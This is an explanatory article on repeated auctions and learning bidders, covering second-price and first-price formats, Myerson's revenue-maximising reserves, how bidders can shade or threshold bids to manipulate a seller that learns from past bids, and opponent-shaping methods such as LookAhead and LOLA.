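# How learning bidders can anticipate how other learners will update their strategies in repeated auctions

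## Repeated auctions and bidders that learn

In a repeated auction, one seller auctions identical or similar items again and again among mostly the same bidders. The largest such markets sell online advertising space. When someone types "pizza delivery" into Google, its system collects the ads whose keywords match, drops those below a minimum standard, and ranks the rest by a score that combines the bid with the ad's quality and several other factors, according to Google's *The ad auction*, a help page for advertisers. The next search sets off a new auction, and a large platform may run billions of them a day. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) also lists Facebook, LinkedIn and Amazon among the companies that sell this way, and gives carbon permits and electricity as examples outside advertising. In the United States alone, digital advertising of all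 kinds brought in $294.6 billion in 2025, as the trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported from the industry's annual count.

Parties that meet this often can learn from one another. Bidders change their bids after seeing what they won and what it cost, and sellers change their minimum prices after seeing the bids. A bidder working out a new strategy can treat everyone else's as fixed, or it can try to predict how the others will change, including in response to its own actions. Understanding what such a prediction could be worth requires some auction theory, which describes a single round, and some theory of learning, which describes what happens between rounds.

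### One round with two bidders

A bidder's *value* for an item is the most it would pay, and only the bidder knows it. Its *bid* is the amount it offers the seller. A winner's *payoff* is its value minus the price, and a loser's is zero. The highest bid wins in both common auction formats, but the formats differ in the price the winner pays.

Suppose two bidders value an item at 0.8 and 0.6. In a *second-price* auction, the winner pays the other's bid. If both bid their values, the first bidder wins, pays 0.6 and keeps a payoff of 0.2. It can't do better with a different bid, because any bid above 0.6 wins at the same price and any bid below 0.6 loses the item and the payoff. The second bidder could win only by bidding above 0.8, and would then pay 0.8 for something it values at 0.6. The same reasoning applies whatever the other bidder bids, so truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. Economists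 call an auction *incentive-compatible* when bidders do best by bidding their true values.

In a *first-price* auction the winner pays its own bid, so a truthful winner earns nothing. Bidders therefore *shade*, or bid below their values, and how far they should shade depends on what their rivals do. If each of n bidders knows only that the others' values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which everyone bids (n−1)/n of its value, which is half for two bidders. Bidders with values of 0.8 and 0.6 then bid 0.4 and 0.3, and the winner pays 0.4, compared with 0.6 in the second-price auction. Over many draws of the two values, however, both formats bring in the same average revenue, 1/3 per round. Google moved its ad exchange, a marketplace for space on publishers' sites, to first-price auctions in 2019 (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024, *Auto-bidding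 and Auctions in Online Advertising*), so bidders there now face the harder problem of deciding how far to shade.

A seller can also set a *reserve price*, the least it will accept. With a reserve of 0.7, the winner of the second-price auction above would pay 0.7 instead of 0.6, and with a reserve of 0.9 the item would go unsold. Nedelec and colleagues describe how the government of New Zealand sold radio licences in 1990 by second-price auction with no reserve. It expected to raise about NZ$250 million but raised about NZ$36 million. For one licence, the top bid was NZ$100,000 and the second was less than NZ$40. In search advertising, the reserve matters most when few advertisers compete. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, an advertiser whose ad is the only eligible one pays the reserve price.

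### The auction that earns the seller most

How high should the reserve be? Start with a single buyer. Let F(v) be the probability that the buyer's value is at most v, and f(v) the corresponding density. At a price r the buyer accepts with probability 1 − F(r), so the seller expects to earn r(1 − F(r)). A slightly higher price earns more on each sale, a gain in proportion to 1 − F(r), but loses the buyers who were just willing to pay r, a loss in proportion to r·f(r). Gain and loss balance where

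r − (1 − F(r))/f(r) = 0.

Replacing r with a value v in the expression on the left gives the *virtual value*, v − (1 − F(v))/f(v). For values uniform on [0,1], F(v) = v and f(v) = 1, so the virtual value is v − (1 − v) = 2v − 1. This is zero at v = 1/2, so the best price is 1/2. The buyer accepts that price half the time, and the seller earns 1/4 on average.

Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that, however many bidders there are, the seller's expected revenue in any incentive-compatible auction where a bid of zero costs nothing equals the expected virtual value of the winner. The seller should therefore give the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, keep it if all virtual values are negative, and charge the winner the lowest bid that would still have won. If virtual values do not always rise with values, the seller first has to smooth them. When all bidders' values come from the same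 distribution, Myerson's auction is a second-price auction with a reserve. For uniform values the reserve is 1/2, regardless of the number of bidders. With two bidders, the item goes unsold a quarter of the time, but Nedelec and colleagues calculate that the seller's revenue rises from 1/3 to 5/12, while each bidder's payoff falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

When bidders' value distributions differ, the highest bid can lose. Suppose one bidder's values are uniform on [0,2] and the other's are uniform on [0,1], so their virtual values are 2v − 2 and 2v − 1. If they bid 1.2 and 0.8 respectively, their virtual values are 0.4 and 0.6, and the lower bid wins at a price of 0.7. The auction handicaps a bidder whom the seller expects to have high values, so bidders can gain by appearing to have low ones. They cannot exploit this in a single isolated round, because the seller's beliefs are already fixed and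 truthful bidding is optimal. But if the seller forms its beliefs from past bids, bidders play what the literature calls an induced game, in which current bids partly determine the rules of later auctions.

### How a bidder learns

A strategy is a rule that turns values into bids. Learning is easier to describe if the rule depends on an adjustable number, its *parameter*. *Applying Opponent Modeling for Automatic Bidding in Online Repeated Auctions* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses *linear shading*, among other rules. Under linear shading, a bidder with value v bids αv and learns by changing α.

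Two linear shaders, which bid fixed fractions α₁ and α₂ of their values, make a useful test case in a first-price auction with values uniform on [0, 1], because one can work out their payoffs by hand. If α₁ is the smaller, the first bidder wins with probability α₁v/α₂ when its value is v and keeps (1 − α₁)v when it wins, so its average payoff per round is α₁(1 − α₁)/(3α₂). If α₁ is the larger, the average is (1 − α₁)(1/2 − α₂²/(6α₁²)).

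A *gradient step* moves the parameter in the direction that raises the payoff, by an amount equal to the slope of the payoff times a *learning rate*. When both bidders have α = 0.8, the slope for each is −0.25, so a learning rate of 0.1 takes α from 0.8 to 0.775. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calls a bidder a *naive learner* if it calculates its slope as if the rival's α will stay the same.

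A *best response* is the strategy that earns a player the most, given the other players' strategies. At a *Nash equilibrium*, everyone plays a best response to everyone else, which here means that both bidders use α = 0.5 and each earns 1/6, or 0.167. In *Stackelberg commitment*, one player fixes its strategy first and the other responds. If one bidder could commit to α = 0.28, the other's best response would be about 0.35, and the first would earn 0.192. The other bidder would also earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, and the seller would earn less.

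Many learning algorithms use no slope and instead track how well each possible bid has done so far. They are usually judged by their *regret*, the payoff that the best single bid would have earned over all past rounds minus the payoff the learner actually earned. A *no-regret learner* is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero over time. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives the standard example of exponential weights, which picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially in its past total payoff. The learning rate sets how fast that probability grows. A high rate makes the learner react quickly, but also makes it react to noise.

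Exponential weights also belongs to the class of *mean-based* algorithms, which *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) defined. If one bid's total payoff so far trails another's by more than γT, where T is the number of rounds, a mean-based learner chooses the trailing bid with probability at most γ, which goes to zero as T grows. Anyone who knows these totals can therefore largely predict the learner's next bid.

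Regret measures how much more a learner could have earned by bidding differently against the bids its rivals actually made. It does not account for how the rivals would have responded to those different bids. When two bidders both use the fraction α = 0.5, neither has any regret, on average, relative to any other fraction, but either could earn more by leading the other to a different fraction.

### Who learns in practice

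Most advertisers give a goal, such as the most clicks for a daily budget, to *autobidding* software, which sets a bid for each auction. In one common method that Aggarwal and colleagues describe, the software sets bids by scaling down every value by the same factor. It adjusts the factor by a gradient step after each auction, bidding lower when spending runs ahead of the budget and higher when it lags. The software may belong to a third party or to the platform that runs the auction. Companies that buy on behalf of many advertisers may face the same seller billions of times a day, which gives them the data and the motive to think beyond the current round.

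Bidding records loosely fit this picture. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's Bing search engine in which most bidders' behaviour was consistent with no-regret learning, and Hartline reports that bids in frequent ad auctions move in cycles and generally look like the output of algorithms. But low regret is only weak evidence of learning, because a perfectly rational bidder would have low regret too.

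Sellers learn as well. In a large field experiment published in 2011, engineers at Yahoo used past bids to set reserve prices for each keyword. Search engines rarely publish how they set reserves. Braverman and colleagues point out that a start-up that is the only bidder on its own name may still face an adaptive opponent, because the seller may adjust the reserve in response to the start-up's earlier bids. They call their evidence for this "anecdotal".

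### What there is to predict

A bidder facing fixed rules and rivals with fixed strategies has a *stationary* problem, meaning that the best bid doesn't change and can be learned from enough data. If a rival is also learning, the best bid changes as the rival's strategy does. Suppose a rival bids 0.30 of its value in the first-price auction. The best response is to bid 0.37 of one's own value. The rival's best response to 0.37 is 0.41, and once the rival switches to that, 0.37 is no longer the best bid. Both bidders keep raising their bids towards 0.5 of value, each responding to a strategy the other has already changed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem as "the learning target moves". It sorts the known remedies by sophistication, from ignoring the changes, through discarding old data, to modelling the other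 agents and even their models of oneself.

The test case distinguishes several meanings of prediction. Suppose both bidders are at the equilibrium, α = 0.5, where each earns 0.167, and one considers dropping to 0.4. If its rival stayed at 0.5, the bidder would earn 0.160 after the drop, so a naive learner rejects the change.

The simplest forecast is of the other bidders' strategies in the next round. The bidder extrapolates from their current learning and chooses its best strategy against the result. At the equilibrium, this adds nothing because the rival's slope is zero and the forecast is still 0.5. Away from equilibrium, the forecast is informative. For example, two bidders at 0.8 can each predict that the other will move to 0.775.

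It is harder for a bidder to forecast how its own change will alter the others' next step. If it drops to 0.4, the rival's slope changes from zero to −0.18, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the rival moves to 0.482. The bidder's payoff at 0.4 then recovers to 0.166, almost its level before the drop. The forecast now depends on the bidder's own choice. Foerster and colleagues make the same distinction between their method and earlier work, which forecast an opponent's update and responded to it but did not try to influence it.

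The bidder can also predict where the others will settle if it keeps the new strategy. If it plays 0.4 every round, its rival settles at about 0.437 and the bidder earns 0.183, about 10% more than at equilibrium, even though the move first looked like a loss. The bidder keeps this gain only if it stays at 0.4, and a naive learner would drift back up because 0.4 is not the best response to 0.437. Hu and colleagues, who build their bidding method on this kind of forecast, justify it for a bidder that weighs future rounds almost as heavily as the present one, so that a few poor rounds at the start hardly count.

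The point where other learners will settle is the most valuable thing for a bidder to know and the hardest to predict. When several others learn at once, where they end up depends on all of their algorithms together. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rival bidders barely move. The learners may also never settle. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) showed that simple autobidding rules in second-price auctions can behave chaotically, so that a tiny error in estimating the starting position grows exponentially. A bidder in such a market could still forecast the next step, but not the long run. It is unclear how often real markets behave this way. For learning in continuous time, the researchers had to construct a market out of carefully chosen items and reserve prices. With discrete steps, two autobidders and two items are enough if the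 learning rate is high.

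## A seller that resets its rules from past bids

A seller that learns from bids can be easier to predict than a rival bidder, because the bidders supply the seller's data, while a rival's next move depends partly on values that nobody else knows. If the seller runs Myerson's auction and keeps re-estimating everyone's values from recent bids, a bidder can work out in advance which rules its own bids will lead to.

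In the earlier example, two bidders have values uniform on [0, 1], and each earns 1/12, or 0.083, per round when both bid truthfully and the reserve is 1/2. Suppose the first bidder starts bidding 0.9 of its value. By direct calculation, its average payoff at first falls to 0.081, because it misses some rounds it would have won at a profit. Then the seller, still treating bids as values, concludes that this bidder's values are uniform on [0, 0.9]. It lowers the bidder's reserve to 0.45 and gives a bid of b the virtual value 2b − 0.9 instead of 2b − 1. The bidder's payoff rises to 0.101, about a fifth more than it earned by bidding truthfully.

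With less shading, the gain is even larger relative to the loss. A bidder who bids 1% below value loses about 0.00002 per round before the seller adjusts and gains about 0.0019 per round afterwards. This does not contradict Myerson's result, which covers a single round.

### The induced game

Tang and Zeng (2016), in *How to Manipulate Truthful Prior-dependent Mechanisms?*, model this situation as a solvable game. The seller first commits to a procedure that turns any set of bid distributions into auction rules. Each bidder then picks a distribution to imitate and bids as if its values came from it. A bidder's payoff is what it earns under the rules that the chosen distributions produce, measured at its true values. Only the bidders are players in this *induced game*, because the seller's procedure fixes its response to their choices. The game's equilibrium describes where repeated adjustments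 by the seller and the bidders would settle, if they settle. To compute it, Tang and Zeng assume that the bidders know one another's true distributions, though they suggest that bidders could also reach it by learning.

Two linear shaders bid α₁v₁ and α₂v₂. The first bidder's bids are uniform on [0, α₁], so a bid b has the virtual value 2b − α₁, which equals α₁(2v₁ − 1). This is positive only if v₁ exceeds 1/2. If the bidder shades more, the reserve, α₁/2, falls along with the bids, but the seller still rejects the lower half of the bidder's values.

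A bidder's payoff follows from Myerson's result about revenue, which also holds for each bidder separately: its average payment equals the average virtual value of the bids with which it wins. If α₁ is at most α₂, a bidder with value v above 1/2 beats its rival with probability 1/2 + α₁(2v − 1)/(2α₂). Its average payoff is therefore the integral, from v = 1/2 to v = 1, of

[v − α₁(2v − 1)] · [1/2 + α₁(2v − 1)/(2α₂)],

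which works out as

[9α₂ + α₁(5 − 6α₂) − 4α₁²]/(48α₂).

At α₁ = α₂ = 1 this is (9 − 1 − 4)/48 = 1/12, as it should be. The payoff is highest where its slope in α₁ is zero, which means 5 − 6α₂ − 8α₁ = 0. If both bidders use the same α, then 14α = 5, so the equilibrium is α = 5/14, or about 0.357. Hu and colleagues report the same equilibrium. Their earlier draft gives a payoff that is too large by α₂/16 because it leaves out the reserve price in rounds when the rival's virtual value is negative. The extra term does not contain α₁, so it doesn't change the slope or the equilibrium.

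At α = 5/14, each bidder earns 0.217, more than two and a half times what they would earn by bidding truthfully, and the seller's revenue falls from 5/12 to 0.149. But this is an equilibrium only if bidders are restricted to linear shading. A bidder free to use any strategy could earn 0.281 against a rival who stays at 5/14.

Suppose such a bidder has value v and the seller assigns its bid the virtual value w. The bidder's average payoff is then (v − w) times the probability that w beats the rival, averaged over v. A bidder who bids w in a first-price auction has the same payoff. Choosing how to mislead a seller who runs Myerson's auction is therefore the same problem as choosing how far to shade in a first-price auction, and Tang and Zeng proved that the two games are equivalent for any value distributions. If two bidders have values uniform on [0, 1], the first-price equilibrium is w =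 v/2. Bids of (v + 1)/4 produce it because they are uniform on [1/4, 1/2], so a bid b has the virtual value 2b − 1/2, which equals v/2.

Every virtual value is now positive, so the seller always sells. The winner pays the loser's bid, each bidder earns 1/6 on average, and revenue is 1/3. The seller loses all the extra revenue that Myerson's auction had earned over a plain second-price auction. The bidders also do worse than they did as linear shaders. A linear shader with a value below 1/2 never competes, which keeps prices low for its rival, but bidders with such values compete again when they can choose any strategy.

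Tang and Zeng found a similar result for simpler rules. When bidders have the same value distribution, a second-price auction with a reserve computed from each bidder's own bids earns no more in its symmetric equilibrium than one without a reserve. They had to restrict bidders to distributions whose virtual values rise with the bid, because no symmetric equilibrium exists with arbitrary distributions.

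### Why bidders who ignore the seller's response return to the truth

Naive learners, who adjust their bids based only on how those bids directly affect their payoffs, never reach these equilibria. Hu and colleagues proved that if all bidders learn this way and the seller keeps re-optimizing, they all end up bidding truthfully.

Suppose both linear shaders use the same α and the seller has fully adjusted to it. A naive bidder, which takes the current rules as given, calculates the slope of its payoff as 5(1 − α)/(12α), which is positive for every α below 1. At α = 0.8 the slope is +0.10, so the bidder raises its bids. A bidder that allowed for the seller's response would calculate a slope of −0.16 and lower them. The naive bidder moves away even from the equilibrium at 5/14, where it calculates a slope of 0.75. With a learning rate of 0.1 it moves to 0.43, the seller raises the reserve to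 match, and the next slope is again positive. Each step looks like an improvement when the bidder takes it, but by the time both bidders reach α = 1, their payoffs have fallen from 0.217 to 0.083.

The printed proof covers two bidders with uniform values who shade their bids linearly. The draft's formula for the slope contains another stray positive term, with the same cause as the α₂/16, that would push bidders to bid above their values. Without that term, the slope is (1 − α) times a positive number, so the drift stops exactly at truthful bidding. Tang and Zeng showed more generally that in any truthful auction whose rules do not depend on the bid distributions, a bidder's payoff rises as its bids approach its values. A naive learner treats every auction as if its rules were fixed in this way. The one exception is a bidder whose bids all fall below the reserve, which wins nothing, has a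 slope of zero, and does not change its bids until the seller lowers the reserve.

Hu and colleagues also saw the drift in simulations. When two linear shaders used the same learning algorithm against a learning seller, most of the algorithms tested converged towards truthful bidding. Some that predicted their opponents' moves earned more but were unstable. The researchers' pseudo-gradient algorithm, which simulates how the seller will re-estimate, settled close to 5/14.

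### Thresholding the virtual value

The bid (v + 1)/4 works well only against a rival who bids in much the same way. *Thresholding at the monopoly price* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) proposed a strategy that requires a bidder to know only its own value distribution and the reserve it currently faces. The seller rejects a truthful bidder's bids below 1/2 because, with a lower reserve, it would lose more revenue on high-value rounds than it would gain on low-value ones. The bidder can change its bids so that the seller no longer loses revenue by lowering the reserve.

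At values of 1/2 and above, it goes on bidding truthfully. At lower values, it raises its bids until the seller no longer gains by refusing them. To see how high they must go, consider what the seller would earn from this bidder alone. A reserve of 1/2 earns 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If the seller instead sets the reserve equal to the bid that the bidder makes at value v, the bidder clears it with probability 1 − v, so the seller earns 1 − v times that bid. This equals 1/4 if the bid is

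1/(4(1 − v)) for v below 1/2.

The bid starts at 1/4 for a value of zero, is 0.357 for a value of 0.3, and meets the truthful bid at 1/2. Each of these bids has a virtual value of zero, so every reserve from 1/4 to 1/2 earns the seller the same amount. A seller who prefers to sell when indifferent lowers the reserve to 1/4. The bidder can avoid relying on this preference by bidding very slightly more at low values, which makes the seller strictly prefer the lower reserve.

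The strategy is profitable even though the bidder always bids more than its value when that value is below 1/2. Suppose the rival is truthful and the seller runs Myerson's auction. With a value below 1/2, the bidder wins whenever the rival's value is also below 1/2, and it pays 1/4. Its own value averages 1/4 in these rounds, so it breaks even. With a value above 1/2, it profits by paying 1/4 instead of 1/2 whenever the rival's value is below 1/2. Its payoff rises from 1/12 to 7/48, an increase of 75%. The seller's revenue and the rival's payoff stay the same, because the whole gain comes from items that would otherwise have gone unsold.

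Nedelec and colleagues mostly studied a simpler format, the "lazy" second-price auction, in which only the highest bidder can win, and only if its bid clears its own reserve. There, thresholding raises the payoff by 57%, from 0.083 to 0.132. A bidder that also knows the distribution of its rival's bids can extend the overbidding to values up to about 0.8 and earn 0.147.

A bidder in Myerson's auction with one truthful rival can earn much more than it would by thresholding, at least after the seller has adjusted its rules. The table shows calculated average payoffs per round.

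| Strategy against a truthful rival | While the seller still assumes truthful bids | After the seller adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful bidding | 1/12 (0.083) | 1/12 (0.083) |
| Thresholding at 1/2 | 1/12 (0.083) | 7/48 (0.146) |
| Linear shading, α close to zero | 0 | close to 3/16 (0.188) |
| The same tiny bid at every value | 0 | close to 1/4 (0.25) |

The 3/16 comes from setting α₂ = 1 in the payoff formula above, which gives (9 − α₁ − 4α₁²)/48, and letting α₁ fall towards zero. The bidder then wins when its own value is above 1/2 and its rival's is below, and pays almost nothing. Tang and Zeng's example of a tiny constant bid does better, since the seller infers that the bidder's value is always that tiny amount and has no reason to set a higher reserve. The bidder wins whenever the rival fails to meet its own reserve, so it earns its average value of 1/2 times a 1/2 chance of winning,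 or 1/4. No strategy can do better in the long run, because the bidder's payoff at a virtual value of w is (v − w)(1 + w)/2, which is highest at w = 0 for values up to 1.

Bidders can find such strategies with machine learning. In *Learning to bid in revenue-maximizing auctions*, Nedelec, El Karoui and Perchet (2019) trained a small neural network to choose bids on the assumption that the seller would re-optimize in response. Against one truthful rival in Myerson's auction, the network earned 0.246, close to the limit of 1/4. The gain was smaller with three truthful rivals. The network then earned 0.079, compared with 0.040 for truthful bidding, and in the lazy second-price auction it earned only 20% more than truthful bidding. They cite a median of six participants in online advertising auctions, so the two-bidder figures probably overstate how much these strategies would gain in practice.

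All these gains also depend on the rival bidding truthfully. If the rival switches to bidding (v + 1)/4, its virtual values are all positive and a tiny constant bid wins almost nothing. In the second-price auction with personal reserves, Tang and Zeng's equilibrium for two uniform bidders is a form of thresholding in which both bid truthfully when their value v is above 3/4 and bid 3/(16(1 − v)) when it is below. Each then earns 1/6, as in an auction with no reserve.

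### Committing to a strategy the seller can follow

All these strategies are Stackelberg commitments, with the bidder as leader and the seller as follower. *Robust Stackelberg buyers in repeated auctions* (Calauzènes, Perchet and colleagues, 2019) points out that the leader's advantage comes from being able to predict the follower. This is a practical reason to prefer thresholding to strategies that look better in theory.

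With some bid distributions, two widely separated reserves earn the seller almost the same revenue. In an example from Nedelec and colleagues, a tiny change in the bidding strategy raised the lowest value the seller would accept from 0.18 to 0.58 and cut the bidder's payoff from 0.14 to 0.09. A seller that searches for a better reserve in small steps may also stop at the wrong one. Under thresholding with the slight extra bid, each step down in the reserve earns the seller a little more, so even a crude search should lead it to the low reserve.

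The bidder also has to keep to its strategy after bringing the reserve down. It could earn more in the next round by bidding closer to its true values, and the same incentive leads naive learners back to truthful bidding. But the seller learns from those bids as well. Calauzènes and colleagues therefore assume that a bidder commits to one strategy for good, since a seller that regularly updates on recent bids would notice a change.

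### Losses at low values

The equilibrium bid (v + 1)/4 exceeds the bidder's value v whenever v is below 1/3, and Hu and colleagues warn that bidders with these values may lose money. If both bidders use the equilibrium bid, a bidder with value v wins with probability v and pays (v + 2)/8 on average when it wins, so it loses money on average if its value is below 2/7. Thresholding against a truthful rival loses money at values below 1/4.

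A bidder whose values vary from round to round accepts these losses to get a lower reserve, an idea Nedelec and colleagues sum up as "Lose small to win big." The losses bring no benefit if the seller does not respond to the bids, for example because it never sets a reserve. In a plain second-price auction against a truthful rival, a thresholding bidder with a value of 0.1 bids 0.278 and loses about 0.011 on average.

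Hu and colleagues rule out losses by capping every bid at the bidder's value. If both bidders bid the lower of v and (v + 1)/4, the seller's best reserve is 1/3, which excludes bidders with values below 1/3. The cap lowers each bidder's average payoff from 0.167 to 0.160. This reduction of about 4% seems modest in exchange for never overpaying, especially for a bidder unsure whether the seller is adjusting at all.

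### What the seller can do

The seller can delay the gains from manipulation. Suppose it starts from the reserve for truthful bidders and needs 1,000 rounds of data before it changes the rules. A bidder that switches to a tiny constant bid gives up 1/12 in each of those rounds and gains an extra 1/6 in every round after them. The switch is worthwhile only if the bidder values a payoff 1,000 rounds away more than a third as much as the same payoff now, which means discounting by less than about 0.11% per round. Companies that bid millions of times a day easily meet this condition. Thresholding requires no patience here because the bidder loses nothing during the wait. The seller rejects the raised bids, just as it would have rejected the values they replace.

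In 2013, Kareem Amin, Afshin Rostamizadeh and Umar Syed analysed the role of patience when a seller posts prices to a single buyer. Calauzènes and colleagues summarise what research has established at the two extremes of patience. A seller much more patient than the bidders can explore for so long that their best strategy is to bid truthfully, and can then collect the full Myerson revenue. Bidders who do not discount the future have a strategy that makes the seller's loss grow in proportion to the number of auctions.

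Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how much of the time the seller spends exploring. Calauzènes and colleagues modelled a seller that first runs second-price auctions without a useful reserve, to gather bids, and then sets a reserve for the remaining rounds. They proved that if the first phase has no reserve and the competition stays the same, there is a critical length for that phase, below which a bidder should threshold and above which it should bid truthfully. In the two-bidder example, thresholding at 1/2 lowers the payoff during exploration only from 0.167 to 0.163 and raises it afterwards from 0.083 to 0.132, so it is better than truthful bidding unless exploration takes up more than about 93% of all rounds. A tiny constant bid is easier to deter because it wins nothing during exploration. Even if the seller then runs Myerson's auction, the tiny bid beats truthful bidding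 only if exploration takes up less than half the rounds.

A more direct defence is to stop using a bidder's own bids to set its reserve. If the seller computes each reserve from the other bidder's bids, and only the highest bidder can win, then truthful bidding is again optimal and two uniform bidders pay the full 5/12. The reserves are right in this case because both bidders have the same value distribution. If instead one bidder's values are uniform on [0, 2] and the other's on [0, 1], the right reserves are 1 and 1/2, but the seller would swap them, undercharging the strong bidder and shutting out the weak one completely. Nedelec and colleagues object that such schemes cannot handle a dominant bidder, and that sellers need reserves most when bidders differ.

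In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling*, Deng, Lavi and colleagues examined a standard learning rule that picks whichever price would have earned the most on past bids, and bidders' incentive to lower that price by changing the bids the rule learns from. Pooling data from many bidders dilutes each one's influence on the price, but this helps little in the markets at issue here, where a few large bidders supply most of the data.

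The seller can also give up learning. In the two-bidder example, a plain second-price auction earns 1/3, at least as much as Myerson's auction earns from bidders who manipulate it. Tang and Zeng found that the plain second-price auction does at least as well as every learning auction they studied when bidders have the same value distribution. They left open how it compares with Myerson's auction when bidders have different distributions. *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (2025) notes that no auction with fixed rules can reliably come close to Myerson's revenue in that case. In the paper's mechanism, the seller still asks for value distributions and uses them, but the rules are designed so that a bidder does best on average by reporting its true distribution.

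## Predicting one gradient step of an opponent

A rival bidder is harder to predict than a seller with a known procedure, but its next small adjustment is the easiest part of its response to forecast. Between 2010 and 2022, machine learning researchers developed the main methods for predicting this adjustment, all derived from one expression, using two-player games much simpler than auctions.

### The expression and its parts

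Let x be one player's strategy and y its opponent's, each a single number, with payoffs U₁(x, y) and U₂(x, y). A naive opponent moves y by η · ∂U₂/∂y, the slope of its own payoff times its learning rate η. The predicting player usually has to guess η, and this guess is the *lookahead rate*. Instead of raising U₁(x, y), the player raises

U₁(x, y + η · ∂U₂/∂y),

its payoff after the opponent's next step. If that step is small, the expression is approximately

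U₁(x, y) + η · ∂U₂/∂y · ∂U₁/∂y.

The second term is the opponent's predicted move times the effect of such a move on the predicting player. To decide which way to change x, the player needs the slope of this sum in x. Both factors of the second term can depend on x, so the slope has three parts:

- own slope: ∂U₁/∂x
- lookahead part: η · ∂U₂/∂y · ∂²U₁/∂x∂y
- shaping term: η · ∂²U₂/∂x∂y · ∂U₁/∂y

A naive learner uses only its own slope. The lookahead term corrects that slope for the opponent's predicted next position. The shaping term measures how a change in x alters the opponent's step, and how much that alteration affects the predicting player's payoff.

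In the first-price auction between two linear shaders, if the first bids x = 0.4 of its value, the other bids y = 0.5, and η = 0.1, the first bidder's own slope is 0.133, so a naive learner would raise its bids. The rival's predicted step is −0.018, and the lookahead part adds only 0.005. The shaping term is −0.051, because lower bids from the first bidder lead the rival to cut its bids further, which helps the first bidder. The total is 0.087, so the first bidder still raises its bids, but by about a third less than a naive learner would.

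The methods differ in which parts they keep. LookAhead keeps the own slope and the lookahead part. Zhang and Lesser (2010) introduced it, though not under that name, in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*. Foerster and colleagues named their method LOLA, after the title of their paper. They kept the own slope and the shaping term but dropped the lookahead part to concentrate on influencing the opponent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, by Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), restored the lookahead part, and later papers generally use "LOLA" for the version with all three parts.

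### What one step is worth in the auction

Against a naive rival, a LookAhead bidder reaches the ordinary equilibrium and earns 0.167, because its forecast has no effect once the rival stops changing its bid. At that equilibrium, LOLA's shaping term still equals −0.067 for a small cut in the bid, so a LOLA bidder moves below the equilibrium.

With η = 0.1, the LOLA bidder settles on bidding about 0.44 of its value and the naive rival about 0.46. The LOLA bidder earns 0.178, compared with 0.192 under the best commitment, so predicting one step captures a little over two fifths of the possible gain. The rival gains even more, earning 0.188, and both gains come at the seller's expense.

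A larger lookahead rate helps up to a point. With η = 0.2, the bidder settles near 0.32 and earns 0.190, almost as much as the best commitment. With η = 0.25, it never settles and keeps cutting its bids towards zero, winning less and less. Once the rival bids less than about 0.4 of its value, a predicted step of that size overshoots the rival's actual best response, so the LOLA bidder overestimates its influence.

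At the equilibrium, the shaping term for a small *increase* in the bid is zero, not −0.067, because the payoff formula changes where the two fractions cross. This change makes the payoff's second derivatives jump, which the general theory assumes does not happen.

### Responding to the forecast

Zhang and Lesser wanted to fix a known fault of naive learning that shows up in matching pennies. Two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins a point from the other player if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. If the matcher plays heads with probability p and the other player with probability q, the slopes of their expected payoffs with respect to their own probabilities are 4q − 2 and 2 − 4p. The only equilibrium is p = q = 1/2, but naive learners circle around it because each adjusts to the strategy the other has just used.

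Suppose the matcher responds to the forecast q + η(2 − 4p) instead of to q. Its slope becomes

4q − 2 − 16η(p − 1/2).

The new term pulls p back towards 1/2, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. Zhang and Lesser proved that in any two-player game with two actions each, strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium if both players look ahead, or if one looks ahead and the other learns naively. The proof requires very small learning steps and a small enough lookahead rate. Singh, Kearns and Mansour had shown in 2000 that the average payoffs of naive learners converge to those of an equilibrium, though their strategies may not converge.

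If the lookahead rate η is too high, the players can get stuck. Suppose both earn 1 when their choices match and 0 when they differ, and one starts out always playing heads and the other always tails. With η = 0.6, each forecasts that the other will soon match its action 60% of the time, so neither switches. They remain mismatched, although either could gain by switching alone.

### Influencing the next step

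Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA mainly on the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. Defecting is always better within a single round, but over many rounds players can do well with *tit-for-tat*, cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move.

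A strategy in their experiments consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Defecting more raises a naive learner's payoff against the current opponent, so the learner drifts towards constant defection. The shaping term adds the effect of the player's strategy on the opponent's learning. If a player cooperates more often after the opponent has cooperated, cooperation becomes more profitable for the opponent, so the opponent's next step moves towards cooperation.

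The researchers trained each pairing 50 times, both in this game and in repeated matching pennies. The players knew the exact slopes in one version and estimated them from batches of 4,000 simulated games in the other.

| Both players | Dilemma: payoff per round | Dilemma: tit-for-tat | Pennies: at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact slopes | −1.98 | 20.8% | 0% |
| LOLA, exact slopes | −1.06 | 81.0% | 98.8% |
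| Naive, estimated slopes | −1.98 | 20.0% | 13.2% |
| LOLA, estimated slopes | −1.17 | 66.4% | 93.2% |

The payoffs are a better guide than the tit-for-tat rates, since naive pairs had a tit-for-tat rate of about 20% but earned almost exactly what constant defectors earn.

When a LOLA player faced a naive one, the LOLA player earned −1.28 and the naive player earned −1.54. Two naive players earned −1.99 each, and two LOLA players earned −1.04 each. LOLA was therefore the better choice against either kind of opponent. The naive player also earned more against a LOLA player than against another naive one, as the naive rival does in the auction.

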